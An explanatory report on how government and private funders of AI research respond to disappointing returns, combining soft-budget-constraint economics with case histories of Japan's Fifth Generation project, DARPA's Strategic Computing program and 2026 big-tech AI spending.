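# How state-directed and market-funded AI programs respond to disappointing returns

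## What counts as a disappointing return, and who can stop the money

Governments and private investors have both funded research in computing and artificial intelligence (AI), and both have at times received much less than they expected. In the early 1980s, Japan, the United States and Britain each started a national program in advanced computing. Meanwhile, American investors backed companies selling expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Most of that money had stopped by the early 1990s. The sums are now far larger. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expected their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips) to total more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 level (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

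Many people believe that governments keep funding disappointing programs after private investors would stop, because a government does not need to make a profit. Testing that belief requires separating the two kinds of program. In a state-directed program, a government mainly decides the goals and whether funding continues. A market-funded program depends on private investment, loans or a company's own earnings. The word "mainly" matters because many programs mix the two. For example, a private contractor building a machine for a defense ministry is working in a state-directed program, even if its shareholders hope to profit.

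### Technical and financial disappointment

A return can disappoint technically, when the technology does less than its backers promised, or financially, when the technology may work well but earns less than its funders expected. A machine that cannot do its job may not be worth buying at any price, but a working data center that earns too little to repay its builder can still be a bargain for someone who later buys it cheaply. A government that wanted a capability rather than income may consider a financial failure a success.

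The programs of the 1980s suffered mainly technical disappointments. The doubts of 2026 are mainly financial, because AI capabilities are advancing fast and customers are paying for them. Amazon reported in October 2026 that revenue at its cloud business had grown 39%. Yet its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus $42.4 billion over the previous twelve months, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier. Сизов (2026) reports these figures in *У гурті інвесторів у штучний інтелект з'явилися сумніви у вартості інфраструктури*. He also reports that AI Mode, a chatbot inside Google's search engine, has become very popular and appears to be drawing revenue away from search advertising, which brings in about half the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet. Growth in that advertising slowed to 12%, the weakest in five quarters. If AI Mode is the reason, technical success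 is causing some of the financial disappointment.

### Who can end a program, and what they watch

In a state-directed program, a ministry usually proposes the budget and decides whether to request a successor program when the planned term ends. Its officials care about the policy goal, but also about their own records. Guriev, in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, argues that bureaucrats in charge of failing state-owned firms prefer to keep them running and gamble on a recovery, because selling them would mean recognizing the loss and their own failure. The argument is about firms, not research programs, but the same incentive seems likely to apply to any official whose career is tied to a project.

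A legislature can refuse to fund a program. Its members answer to voters and weigh the program against the rest of the budget, so it can lose its money for reasons unrelated to its results. The program manager, who awards the contracts, sees the technical results first and can often move money from one contractor or goal to another without anyone announcing a failure.

On the private side, a lender watches whether the borrower can repay, and can stop a program by declining the next loan. A parent company watches its total earnings, and can keep a losing program going for years if another business pays for it. Shareholders have less direct power than reports of market falls suggest. Alphabet's shares lost 12% in one day in late October 2026, its worst day on record. But the investors who sold could not cut a budget of up to $205 billion, which, as Сизов notes, the company expected to raise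 again in 2027. Selling makes new capital more expensive and puts pressure on the board, which then decides whether to cut the budget.

Whoever decides can respond to a disappointment in several ways:

- Closure: the funder ends the program before its planned term.
- Expiry without renewal: the program runs to its planned end and gets no successor.
- Redirection: the budget stays and its purpose changes.
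- Refinancing: the funder gives the project more money after it has spent its first funding.
- Expansion: the funder enlarges the program in spite of the disappointment, or because of it.

Expiry is the easiest of these to misread. The funder seems to persist while the program runs and then retreat when it ends, but it may only have kept to the original schedule.

### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the best-known account of funders who keep paying in the 1970s, to explain why loss-making socialist firms survived. A budget constraint ordinarily ties what a firm spends to what it earns. According to Kornai's *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), it softens when another institution, typically a paternalistic state, will cover the excess through means such as subsidies, tax exemptions and cheap credit. The degree of softness is the firm's own estimate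 of the probability of rescue. The people running a loss-making project therefore expect more money under a soft budget constraint and closure under a hard one.

Whether a budget constraint is soft depends on what the people running a program had reason to expect when they began, so one rescue proves little. Kornai (2014), in *The soft budget constraint*, insists on this point and also objects to confining the idea to socialist firms. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, give an example from a market economy, the American government's bailout of the savings and loan associations, a class of mortgage lenders. Neither a second government payment nor private ownership is therefore enough to show whether a program's constraint is soft or hard.

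### Why a single large funder pays again

Most explanations of the syndrome Kornai described were political, such as that governments feared unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) offered an economic explanation in which the funder cares only about money and calculates correctly.

In their model, entrepreneurs with no capital of their own ask a lender for funds. Some have quick projects, which cost one unit and finish in one period. Others have slow projects, which cost one unit in each of two periods and pay nothing until they finish. The entrepreneurs know which kind they have, but the lender finds out only after spending the first unit.

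Suppose a funder has already spent 1 on a project that turns out to be slow and needs 1 more to return 1.2. The project was a bad bet, because finishing it loses 0.8 on a total cost of 2. But stopping now would lose 1, so finishing leaves the funder 0.2 better off. A funder with another unit to spend will therefore pay, which means any earlier threat to close slow projects was not credible. The same problem arises for any slow project whose return, net of the cost of supervising it, is between 1 and 2.

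The damage starts earlier, when people apply for funding. Dewatripont and Maskin focus on the case where an entrepreneur gains privately from a finished project, through reputation or perks, and suffers if it is abandoned. People with slow projects then apply only if they expect the funder to keep paying until the project is finished.

To make stopping believable, Dewatripont and Maskin propose dividing the money among lenders. If the first lender has only one unit, a slow project must find its second unit elsewhere. The second lender cannot count on the same gain of 0.2 from funding the project, because it cannot observe supervision.

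Suppose, with invented numbers, that the finished project pays 2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Careful supervision by the first lender costs 0.4 and gives an 80% chance of success; careless supervision costs nothing and gives 40%. A single funder supervises carefully and expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.4 = 1.2, the return in the example above. If the second lender lends 1 and trusts the first to be careful, it will ask for 1.25 of the 2, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. That leaves the first lender 0.75 if the project succeeds, so it expects 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.2 from careful supervision and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 from careless supervision. It will therefore be careless. Foreseeing this, the second lender would need 2.5 to cover a 40% chance of repayment. The project never pays more than 2, so the second lender refuses and the project ends.

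Dewatripont and Maskin prove the general case. Let a be the probability of success, R the payment on success, and c(a) the cost of the supervision that achieves a. A single funder increases supervision until its marginal cost equals the payment, c′(a) = R. With two lenders, the second must receive 1/a on success to break even, so the first supervises less, stopping at c′(a) = R − 1/a. The net return on a finished slow project therefore falls from Π₁ with one funder to Π₂ with two. When Π₂ < 1 < Π₁, the single funder finances both good and slow projects and finishes both, while scattered lenders finance only the good ones because nobody with a slow project applies. When Π₁ and Π₂ are both above 1, or both below it, the structure of lending makes no such difference to which projects get money.

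A government may be softer still. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that a funder will refinance more readily if it counts the benefits to everyone involved and not only its own profit. A lender would refuse to refinance a slow project that would return 0.9, but a ministry that values the jobs or skills the project preserves at 0.2 would pay. Maskin and Xu describe another route to softness, from the economist D. Li, in which managers share the decision with the funder. Refinancing then goes ahead at a loss to the funder if the managers gain more from finishing than the funder loses.

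Still, the core of the model contains no government. The outcome depends on whether the party that made the first payment can also make the second. Dewatripont and Maskin say that a "large" creditor in their sense is really a liquid one, and that a central state is soft because it can print money. A company with a great deal of cash also fits this description. *Disruptive innovation and R&D ownership structures* extends the theory to large corporations, which have the same trouble stopping uncertain research that they own outright, and treats outside partners as a way of committing to stop. Its evidence is that drug companies with more research alliances won approval for more new kinds of drug. That fits the theory, though companies with more alliances could also have been better at research to begin with.

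Large technology companies had paid for the AI spending of 2026 mostly from their own operations. Forecasts for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle put capital expenditure above operating cash flow in each fiscal year from 2026 to 2028, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026), a Chinese summary of research by S&P Global Market Intelligence. If those forecasts hold, the companies will have to cover the difference from savings or outside funding. By Dewatripont and Maskin's reasoning, dependence on outside funding should make their budget constraints harder than before.

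A funder that refinances a disappointing project is not necessarily making a mistake, because hard budget constraints can discourage good slow projects. Suppose the model also includes a slow but very profitable project, returning well over 2, that lenders cannot tell from a bad slow project at the halfway point. Small lenders who expect unfinished projects to be bad will refuse to refinance any of them. Capable entrepreneurs foresee this and choose quick, modest projects, so the unfinished projects really are the bad ones. This can happen no matter how many of the entrepreneurs are capable. If the long projects are profitable enough, the same economy could instead settle into a pattern of large lenders and long projects that leaves everyone at least as well off. Dewatripont and Maskin suggested that American and British finance resembled the short-term pattern and German and Japanese finance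 the long-term one. *When soft budget constraints promote innovation* (2020) also draws on Japan, and argues against Kornai that soft constraints can help innovation where governments enforce competition and regulate finance well.

The model also leaves out reputation. A ministry that funds programs for decades might close one as a warning to the rest. Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, concedes that models of this kind simply assume such reputations fail, but they may sometimes work. Harrison (2003) found that in Soviet military research, sunk costs softened the budgets of individual projects, but officials hardened them again from time to time. In 1939 they ended work on steam engines for aircraft despite what they had already spent. A single state funder can therefore stop paying for a project after investing in it.

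### Screening early or stopping late

Research adds a difficulty because neither the funder nor the innovator knows at the outset whether a project is good. Qian and Xu (1992), in *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, called this the "too-early-to know" feature of innovation. They called the continuation of inferior projects under soft budget constraints its "too-late-to stop" consequence. A funder that cannot stop projects later can only compensate by choosing more carefully at the start, using committees and expert reviews. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, worked out when this screening is a poor substitute for stopping projects later.

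In Maskin and Xu's model, a funder may first screen proposals, which causes a delay. An approved project then needs I₁ for research, during which the innovator, but not the funder, learns whether it will be cheap or expensive to complete. Development costs I₂. A cheap project is then finished, and has an expected revenue of pR, the probability of success times the payoff. An expensive one needs a further I₃. Maskin and Xu assume that pR > I₁ + I₂, so cheap projects are worth starting. They also assume that I₃ < pR < I₁ + I₂ + I₃, so expensive projects are not worth starting but are worth finishing once I₁ and I₂ have been spent.

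Suppose research costs 0.2, development costs 0.8, an expensive project needs a further 1, and expected revenue is 1.2. Under a hard constraint, an innovator who discovers that the project is expensive knows that nobody will pay the final 1, so they give up after research and the loss is 0.2. Under a soft constraint, the innovator keeps quiet and carries on, and the loss is 0.8. If research instead costs 0.9 and development 0.1, then by the time anyone knows the project is expensive, quitting loses 0.9 and finishing still loses 0.8, so the ability to stop is worthless.

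This arithmetic is consistent with Qian and Xu's claim that soft constraints do more harm when the research stage is cheap. In their account, the harm is also greater when experts know little about a technology beforehand. A committee can screen out most bad proposals when experts understand the technology, but otherwise it rejects some promising ones, delays the rest, and passes bad ones to a funder that cannot stop them. A centralized system may also run fewer projects in parallel, especially when uncertainty is high and research is cheap, which is when many attempts would help most.

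Qian and Xu use this to explain why centralized economies did badly in computers but not in nuclear technology or aerospace. Maskin and Xu add that engineers understood the physics of aerospace from the outset, while the science behind computers was still at an early stage when Soviet work on them began. The explanation fits these cases well, but it rests on a handful of industries whose outcomes economists already knew. Military priority could also explain some of the contrast, although armed forces wanted computers too.

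Central funding probably suits some AI work better than other work. A state that plans well may do well at building another data center for a familiar kind of model, which resembles aerospace in its known methods and high costs. Using small teams and cheap experiments to look for an undiscovered method is closer to the work that Qian and Xu would expect a central funder to do worst.

### Four questions for every case

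The models suggest what to look for in an actual program, and in what order:

1. What did its backers promise? The answer fixes whether the disappointment was technical, financial or both, and whether the funder ever wanted a profit.
2. Who could stop it? This means the particular ministry, legislature, manager, lender or parent company, what it was watching, and whether it could pay a second time without asking anyone else.
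3. What did they do? They may have closed the program, let it expire, redirected it, refinanced it or expanded it, and often they did more than one of these in turn.
4. What survived? Trained people, machines, methods and companies can outlast the budget that paid for them, and a program that ran its full term may leave less behind than one that somebody cut short.

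## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1993

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. Engineers sorted earlier computers into four generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to chips holding very large numbers of transistors. The fifth generation was also supposed to change how computers worked. Its machines would draw conclusions from stored knowledge using many processors at once, whereas a conventional computer carried out one instruction after another.

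Planning took three years. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) contains an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers. Committees met well over a hundred times and considered supercomputers and workstations, among other things, before choosing machines for logical inference. Furukawa said that Japanese computing had caught up with the best foreign technology, and that officials wanted to move on to original research with all its risks. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had first reported on the project ten years earlier, recalled another motive, the hope that it would refute accusations that Japan only exploited other countries' knowledge.

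The plan promised a prototype with about 1,000 processors, capable of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second. It also included ways to communicate with the machine through speech, images and ordinary language, according to the project's official final evaluation, *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* (1993).

### Why logic programming

A logic program consists of facts and rules. The programmer states what is true, and the computer works out what follows. Here is a two-line example in Prolog, the best-known language of this kind:

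```
parent(aiko, ben). parent(ben, chie).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first line records that Aiko is a parent of Ben and that Ben is a parent of Chie. The second line is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. The symbol ":-" means "if", and the comma between the two conditions means "and". To find Aiko's grandchildren, the computer sets X to Aiko, finds Ben as a possible Y, and then finds Chie as Z. The programmer does not have to write out this search. Each step in it is roughly one logical inference.

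Logic programming was attractive partly because knowledge about, say, the law could take the same form as the program that used it. A single language could then connect the hardware to the applications, which is why *Aim of the Project*, a statement by ICOT, the institute that ran the research, gave logic programming the central place. Logic programs also seemed easy to divide among processors. To find the grandchildren of a woman with ten children, for example, ten processors could each look up the children of one of them.

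Dividing the work among processors was hard because, as Kahn pointed out in *FGCS Assessment*, a processor's branch of the search may turn out to be useless at any moment. Prolog also lacked a way to describe processes that run side by side. ICOT's researchers therefore designed a new language, GHC, and built the project's main language, KL1, around it. When several rules might apply, a GHC program commits to one whose opening test succeeds and drops the others. This made parallel work more manageable but gave up the automatic search through alternatives that makes the grandparent example convenient. Kahn thought the designers had clearly favored parallelism.

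### ICOT and the computer makers

MITI and private companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in April 1982. It started with about 40 researchers and had grown to about 200, including foreign visitors, by the time Michard (1992) described it. Most of the Japanese staff were on loan. 황 (1992), in *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過*, counted 184 scientists and engineers from the major computer companies, none older than 35. They typically stayed three years before returning to their employers, according to Warren's *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*. The companies also worked on the project as subcontractors.

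MITI covered the whole research budget, so a manufacturer could lend engineers, build hardware under contract and learn from both without deciding whether to invest its own money in the technology. The companies' doubts about the product therefore posed little direct threat to the project's funding.

The work had three stages: basic technology, then subsystems, then the complete prototype. The annual averages below are calculated from Kahaner's spending figures for each stage.

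| Stage | Fiscal years | Spending (billion yen) | Average per year (billion yen) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Initial | 1982–84 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | 22 | 5.5 |
| Final, as planned | 1989–91 | 21 | 7.0 |
| Extra year | 1992 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

These rounded amounts add up to ¥54.6 billion. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a more exact total of ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and the official evaluation also puts it at about ¥54 billion. Some accounts give just under ¥57 billion, which is too high for the eleven years but may include the two-year project that followed. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) dates the end of the Fifth Generation to March 1995, when that follow-on finished, so at least some accounts treat the two as one project. Two years of modest follow-on work could plausibly have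 cost the extra ¥3 billion or so, but this is a guess.

MITI had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance. According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the project's leaders were also supposed to revise their plans at the end of every stage, and the budget was to depend on what they had achieved. In principle, the government therefore had many chances to cut funding. Yet average annual spending rose with each planned stage, even though, as 황 notes, people had expected unsatisfactory technical results since the late 1980s.

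The last stage may still have cost less than MITI had announced. Tech Monitor reported plans to spend about $240 million between 1989 and 1992. MITI spent ¥24.6 billion, or about $190 million at Ishikawa's exchange rate, though changes in the value of the yen could explain part of the gap.

### What the researchers built

ICOT's engineers first built a workstation for running logic programs one step at a time, then a series of parallel inference machines. The largest had 512 processors and reached a peak of 156 million inferences per second. Another reached 153 million with only 256 processors. According to the official evaluation, these speeds were about 100 times that of a general-purpose mainframe and well above the goal of 100 million.

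That is a fair reading of the lower end of the target, but no machine approached the upper end of 1 billion inferences per second. The project reached the promised 1,000 processors only if those in five different models are counted together. Inferences per second is also a favorable measure for these machines, because their designers had optimized them for inference.

Results on whole programs are better evidence. According to ICOT, a theorem prover called MGTP ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. It also settled some open questions in group theory, a branch of algebra. Circuit simulation is much harder to divide among processors, but a circuit simulator still ran 166 times faster on 256 processors. The researchers also wrote a program that used statutes and past judgments to suggest how the law might apply to a new case.

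The researchers never built the interfaces for speech and images. Handling speech or pictures as knowledge required an enormous store of organized background information, and from the middle of the project the researchers narrowed their work to natural language and knowledge representation. Even there they produced tools and experimental systems but no finished interface. MITI had thus redirected part of the budget years before the end, and it had also added work on genetics and law that the original plan did not mention.

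### Why the companies did not use the machines

The computer makers had helped to build these machines but still did not want them. Although a field can go five years without producing a product, Gallaire found the makers' lack of interest disappointing in *Report on FGCS Project*. Having run ECRC, a European laboratory with similar interests, he had expected at least some use by the end. He wondered whether MITI had tried hard enough to win the manufacturers' real support, but acknowledged that this may have been difficult after TRON and SIGMA, two other Japanese computing projects.

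The project's special-purpose hardware competed with ordinary microprocessors, which became faster every year. A company that bought standard chips got those improvements without any design work, whereas a special machine had to be redesigned to keep up. Stevens (1992), in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, concluded that special-purpose hardware gave knowledge-based programs no performance advantage over general-purpose hardware. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, thought the manufacturers had gained some experience in designing processors but could presumably have gained it from a more conventional design.

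Customers would also have had to abandon their existing software and learn an unfamiliar language, and the demonstrations gave them little reason to. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, thought the demonstrations were of high quality but believed that other groups had done similar things on conventional computers. Shapiro's explanation was that ICOT's staff had developed the applications, when the people who needed such programs should have done it. Outsiders could do little to make up for this because most of the software ran only on ICOT's machines.

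Demand was also weaker than the planners had expected in 1981, and many companies had left the field. According to Kahn, the limit on commercial AI was people's ability to describe new problems in a form that a computer could use, not hardware or software. For example, a faster inference machine would not help a hospital that could not write down what its doctors knew.

This seems to be the most important reason. Ordinary chips explain why companies did not want special hardware, but the companies could have moved the software to ordinary chips if customers had been asking for it.

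### Was it a scientific success?

Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what MITI wanted from the project. Nakamura and Shibuya argue that MITI never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive and wanted basic research for the whole world. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, put the economic impact by then at "probably close to zero", a total failure by an economist's standard. But he rejected that standard for basic research, expected large economic effects in the long run, and called the project an "outstanding success".

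The case for the project's scientific success rests partly on how little anyone knew in 1982 about running irregular, knowledge-heavy programs on hundreds of processors. ICOT's researchers developed a language, an operating system and methods for distributing work among the processors, and showed that these worked together. They also developed languages in which a programmer could state a problem as a set of constraints, including non-linear equations, and have the computer solve it. Gallaire was disappointed with the use made of the work, but he thought its scientific success was beyond dispute.

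The project also changed Japanese computer science. Engineers from rival companies worked together and used electronic mail, which was unusual in the corporate culture of the early 1980s. By Tick's account, ICOT produced an unusually high share of doctorates for a Japanese research organization and supplied professors to most major universities.

The researchers never showed that their approach was better than the alternatives. Shapiro believed they had met their technological goals, but thought the applications showed only that the approach was practical. The fixed plan may also have limited their scientific results. In *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, Haridi and Sundström judged that the last four years went mostly into building prototypes of technology the researchers had already envisioned. Haridi and Sundström would have made funding for each stage depend on progress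 in the previous one, which is close to what ICOT's planners had described. Warren likewise thought that milestones and hardware deliverables had left too little room to change direction.

The evaluators were hardly neutral. In the preface to the collected evaluations, ICOT (1992) explains that it asked overseas researchers who had collaborated with the project for their opinions. Shapiro had designed one of the languages that inspired GHC, and Tick had spent a year at ICOT. Their praise therefore deserves less weight, and their criticisms perhaps more.

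Stevens judged the project by the questions it had answered. He concluded that a whole, useful computing system can be built on logic programming, but that such systems are not so much easier to use that people will switch to them at once. Asked whether Japan had become more visible in computer science, his answer was "Absolutely yes." He pointed out that a negative result is not a failure in basic research, and that no other country had been willing to pay for these answers.

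On that view, the project was a scientific success whose main finding was discouraging. The view is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether Japan needed to spend ¥54 billion to find this out. Several speakers at the evaluation workshop thought the hardware would matter less than the software in the long run, and some called the heavy investment in hardware a mistake. As Qian and Xu would expect of a central funder, MITI put its effort into the initial choice. Its committees deliberated for three years and then backed one approach for a decade. Gallaire defended this concentration, arguing that work on one part of a new technology helps with the others. But it also made the whole program depend on logic programming being the right choice.

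### How the project ended

MITI had set a ten-year term ending in March 1992. Halfway through the final stage, it added an eleventh year so that the researchers could evaluate and improve the complete system. Since November 1991, an official committee had been considering what should come next.

In the first week of June 1992, ICOT presented its results at an international conference in Tokyo, and MITI announced that anyone could have the software for free. Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reproduces a *New York Times* report of 5 June that described the project as "fizzling to a close" without producing technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The reporter added that Japan's ability to stick to a plan, usually a strength, had become a liability because the industry had meanwhile gone in another direction.

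ICOT held a closed workshop on the evening of 3 June to collect opinions from its foreign guests. The extra year was no longer in question, since ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) invited comments on what the institute should do after March 1993. To Shapiro, the evening seemed like "well-orchestrated psychological warfare against the two MITI officials attending". One after another, members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" praised the project and urged the officials to extend ICOT's life. Shapiro then made a similar case himself. As far as he knew, the others had not coordinated, and he acknowledged that so much agreement might mean they were right.

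They mainly argued that free software would be worthless without people to maintain it. Kahn warned that researchers consider software dead if it has not changed for 18 months. Michard wanted MITI to guarantee a strong team for perhaps ten years, and Tick proposed a permanent national institute of computer science. Shapiro proposed a much cheaper plan, in which ICOT would move its software to ordinary computers and award about 50 research grants of ¥10 million a year to groups that wanted to use it. The grants would have cost ¥500 million a year, about 7% of what MITI had been spending in the final stage.

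The researchers got a two-year follow-on project, from April 1993 to March 1995, to move the KL1 software onto ordinary Unix computers. It is hard to tell whether the speeches made any difference, because the official committee recommended the same kind of work in its interim report that month. The follow-on was far less than a permanent institute, but it did extend government support. MITI had also budgeted ¥3.6 billion for fiscal 1992. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* repeats a popular but mistaken account in which the government cut off all support that year.

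### Real World Computing

By the time of the workshop, MITI already had another computing program under way. On 19 and 20 May 1992, two weeks before the Tokyo conference, a committee met to set up a research association for Real World Computing. The plan again covered ten years. According to 황, its technical targets were a parallel system with about a million processors and a neural computer (loosely modeled on the brain) with a million artificial neurons. The general aim was "flexible" computing, meaning machines that could take in sights and sounds as people do, learn for themselves and respond intelligently.

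This time MITI presented the program as a search for basic techniques and did not promise a particular computer, which made a visible failure less likely. It also wanted more work from universities and had invited the United States to take part, though the Americans agreed to join only in optoelectronics, which combines light with electronic circuits. Stevens wondered whether Japan was retreating from risk. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, was struck by how similar the new planning documents were to those of 1982.

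There is little evidence on the scale of the successor program. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, describes its funding as similar to the Fifth Generation's. If that is right, MITI maintained its spending on ambitious computing research after the disappointment but moved the money from logic to learning and neural networks, which are closer to the methods behind the AI systems of the 2020s.

The Fifth Generation project expired rather than collapsing or persisting. It ran for its full term, then got one extra year at about half the previous annual budget and a small project to rescue the software. Before the deadline, MITI did persist, and the annual budget kept rising despite weak commercial interest. The deadline then let its officials stop paying for logic machines without declaring them a failure, a way out that Guriev's bureaucrats lack. Having a new program ready probably made this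 even easier.

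## DARPA's Strategic Computing program, 1983–1993

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American military, announced its Strategic Computing program. The goal was machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, understand speech and reason. DARPA provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Strategic Computing added about $1 billion over ten years. This was more than twice the cost of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had helped DARPA win the money from Congress.

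*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reconstructs the program from interviews and internal documents. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before it was finished, and never gave Roland and Shiman full access to its records. Their budget figures therefore have gaps, but they had less reason to be lenient than the people who evaluated the Fifth Generation.

### A pyramid and three applications

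Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office (and is not the Kahn who assessed the Japanese project), pictured the program as a pyramid. Shared infrastructure, such as a service that made experimental chips for university researchers, formed the base. Microelectronics sat above it, followed by new kinds of computer, mainly parallel machines, and then AI software. Each layer would supply the next. Better chips would make a parallel machine faster, so it could run a more demanding vision program, which could steer a vehicle.

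Kahn wanted to fund the lower layers and see what became possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed that Congress would not pay for a "technology base" without knowing what it was for, and insisted on three military applications:

- The Autonomous Land Vehicle, intended for the army, would plan a route and drive it without a human driver.
- The Pilot's Associate, for the air force, would use five cooperating expert systems to advise a pilot during a mission.
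- Naval battle management would use expert systems to track the readiness of ships and help commanders plan.

Cooper also expected the applications to drive the research, because their builders would need better vision software and faster machines. But DARPA started the applications and the research at about the same time, so the builders had to begin with equipment they could buy and hope to replace it later.

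Unlike MITI, DARPA spread its money widely. By the end of 1985 it was funding 92 projects at 60 institutions, more variety than Qian and Xu would expect from a central funder. With so many contractors using different machines, languages and standards, their results were hard to combine.

### Planned and actual budgets

DARPA's original plan called for $95 million in fiscal 1985 and $150 million a year after that. Funding fell short of the plan in every year for which Roland and Shiman give a figure.

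| Fiscal year | Original plan ($ million) | Allocation ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1985 | 95 | 68.2 |
| 1986 | 150 | 116 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102.3 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |
| 1990 | 150 | under 100 |

Some of these allocations overstate what DARPA could spend on the program. Congress reserved $12 million of the 1986 money for a computing center at Syracuse University, and DARPA reported only $115 million for 1988 in its annual report.

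Most of the program's early funding shortfall came from decisions unrelated to its results. In 1985 DARPA handed its work on gallium arsenide chips to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defense program. Congress then cut defense research, and in December 1985 Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to balance the federal budget. Reagan exempted missile defense and military personnel, so the rest of the Defense Department had to absorb their share of the cuts.

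This first round of cuts hurt parallel computing much more than AI. Between January and August 1986, that year's budget for parallel machines fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, while the AI budget fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million. Stephen Squires, who managed the work on parallel machines, made up part of the loss by offering to help the missile-defense office with its computing. In return, that office offered $15.2 million for 1987 and larger amounts in later years.

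### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need to execute 10 to 100 billion instructions per second. Computers in 1983 could execute 30 to 40 million, and the new ones also had to fit into 15 cubic feet. Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable and then made it about 20% more demanding. After they objected, he slowed the schedule, but they still considered it too hard.

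In August 1984 DARPA awarded the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle. The university groups and companies developing more advanced vision software did not get their contracts until 1985 or 1986. DARPA added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned. Roland and Shiman suggest that it may have wanted something to show during the congressional budget hearings.

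Martin Marietta's engineers had no time to experiment, so they bought most of the parts ready-made. They mounted a fiberglass shell, fourteen feet long and ten feet high, on an eight-wheeled chassis and put a video camera at the front. The software worked in three steps:

1. A vision program found the edges of the road in the camera's images and calculated a series of points along the middle.
2. A reasoning program compared these points with earlier ones, discarded results that looked wrong, and chose a path.
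3. A control program compared the path with the vehicle's actual position and corrected the steering.

In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,016 meters of mostly straight road in 1,060 seconds, at about 3.5 kilometers per hour. It used vision for 870 meters and stored data for the rest. The rules allowed it to drive without vision for up to a quarter of the distance.

The November 1985 test allowed no blind driving. The vehicle had to reach 10 kilometers per hour on a straight road, take a sharp curve at 3 kilometers per hour, stop at a junction, turn around and drive back. It passed, though it often behaved erratically. The next demonstration, in June 1986, went so well that Kelly repeated it for the press.

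The engineers achieved these results partly by concentrating on what each test required. Detecting a road by computer was much harder than expected. The software had trouble with shadows, patches of new asphalt, dirt tracked onto the pavement by other vehicles, and, in autumn, the glint of low sun off pebbles in the road surface.

No single program could cope with every road. One that assumed the ground was flat ran quickly but was inaccurate and failed on slopes. Another handled hills but not curves, and a third handled curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. An outside observer worried that the demonstrations were pushing Martin Marietta to cut corners by using the flat-ground program. A contractor's obstacle-avoidance software worked only on roads, so its developers could not test it in a parking lot.

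DARPA had also intended the vehicle as a test bed for outside researchers. But Martin Marietta ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, which left little time for anyone else's software. Its computers did not run Unix, the operating system universities used, so visitors had to adapt their programs first. The speed targets discouraged work best done slowly, such as finding good ways to divide an image into regions.

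Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built their own vehicle, a converted Chevrolet van called Navlab. In early tests it moved at 10 centimeters per second. The researchers could take more risks because a failure in a Pittsburgh park would not embarrass DARPA in front of Congress.

By 1987 the land vehicle was beginning to benefit from the research as Cooper had hoped. Martin Marietta had received route-planning and obstacle-detection software from Carnegie Mellon and installed Warp, a parallel computer developed there with DARPA's money. That summer, a team from Hughes, another contractor, used a digital map and the vehicle's sensors to send it across open country, around gullies, bushes and rocks. According to Roland and Shiman, no autonomous vehicle had done this before. In the November demonstration, the land vehicle averaged 14 kilometers per hour on the road, 4 more than DARPA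 required, and reached a top speed of 20. It also steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8 kilometers per hour.

The next day, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met to consider the vehicle's future. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called the program "too much demo-driven", because the engineers spent so much effort looking for existing techniques that would work in a demonstration. DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed. Few researchers used it, and many of those who did mainly wanted sensor images to take back to their laboratories.

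The first phase had cost over $13 million, and the test bed and related work would have cost another $5–6 million a year. The army had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle. One officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency.

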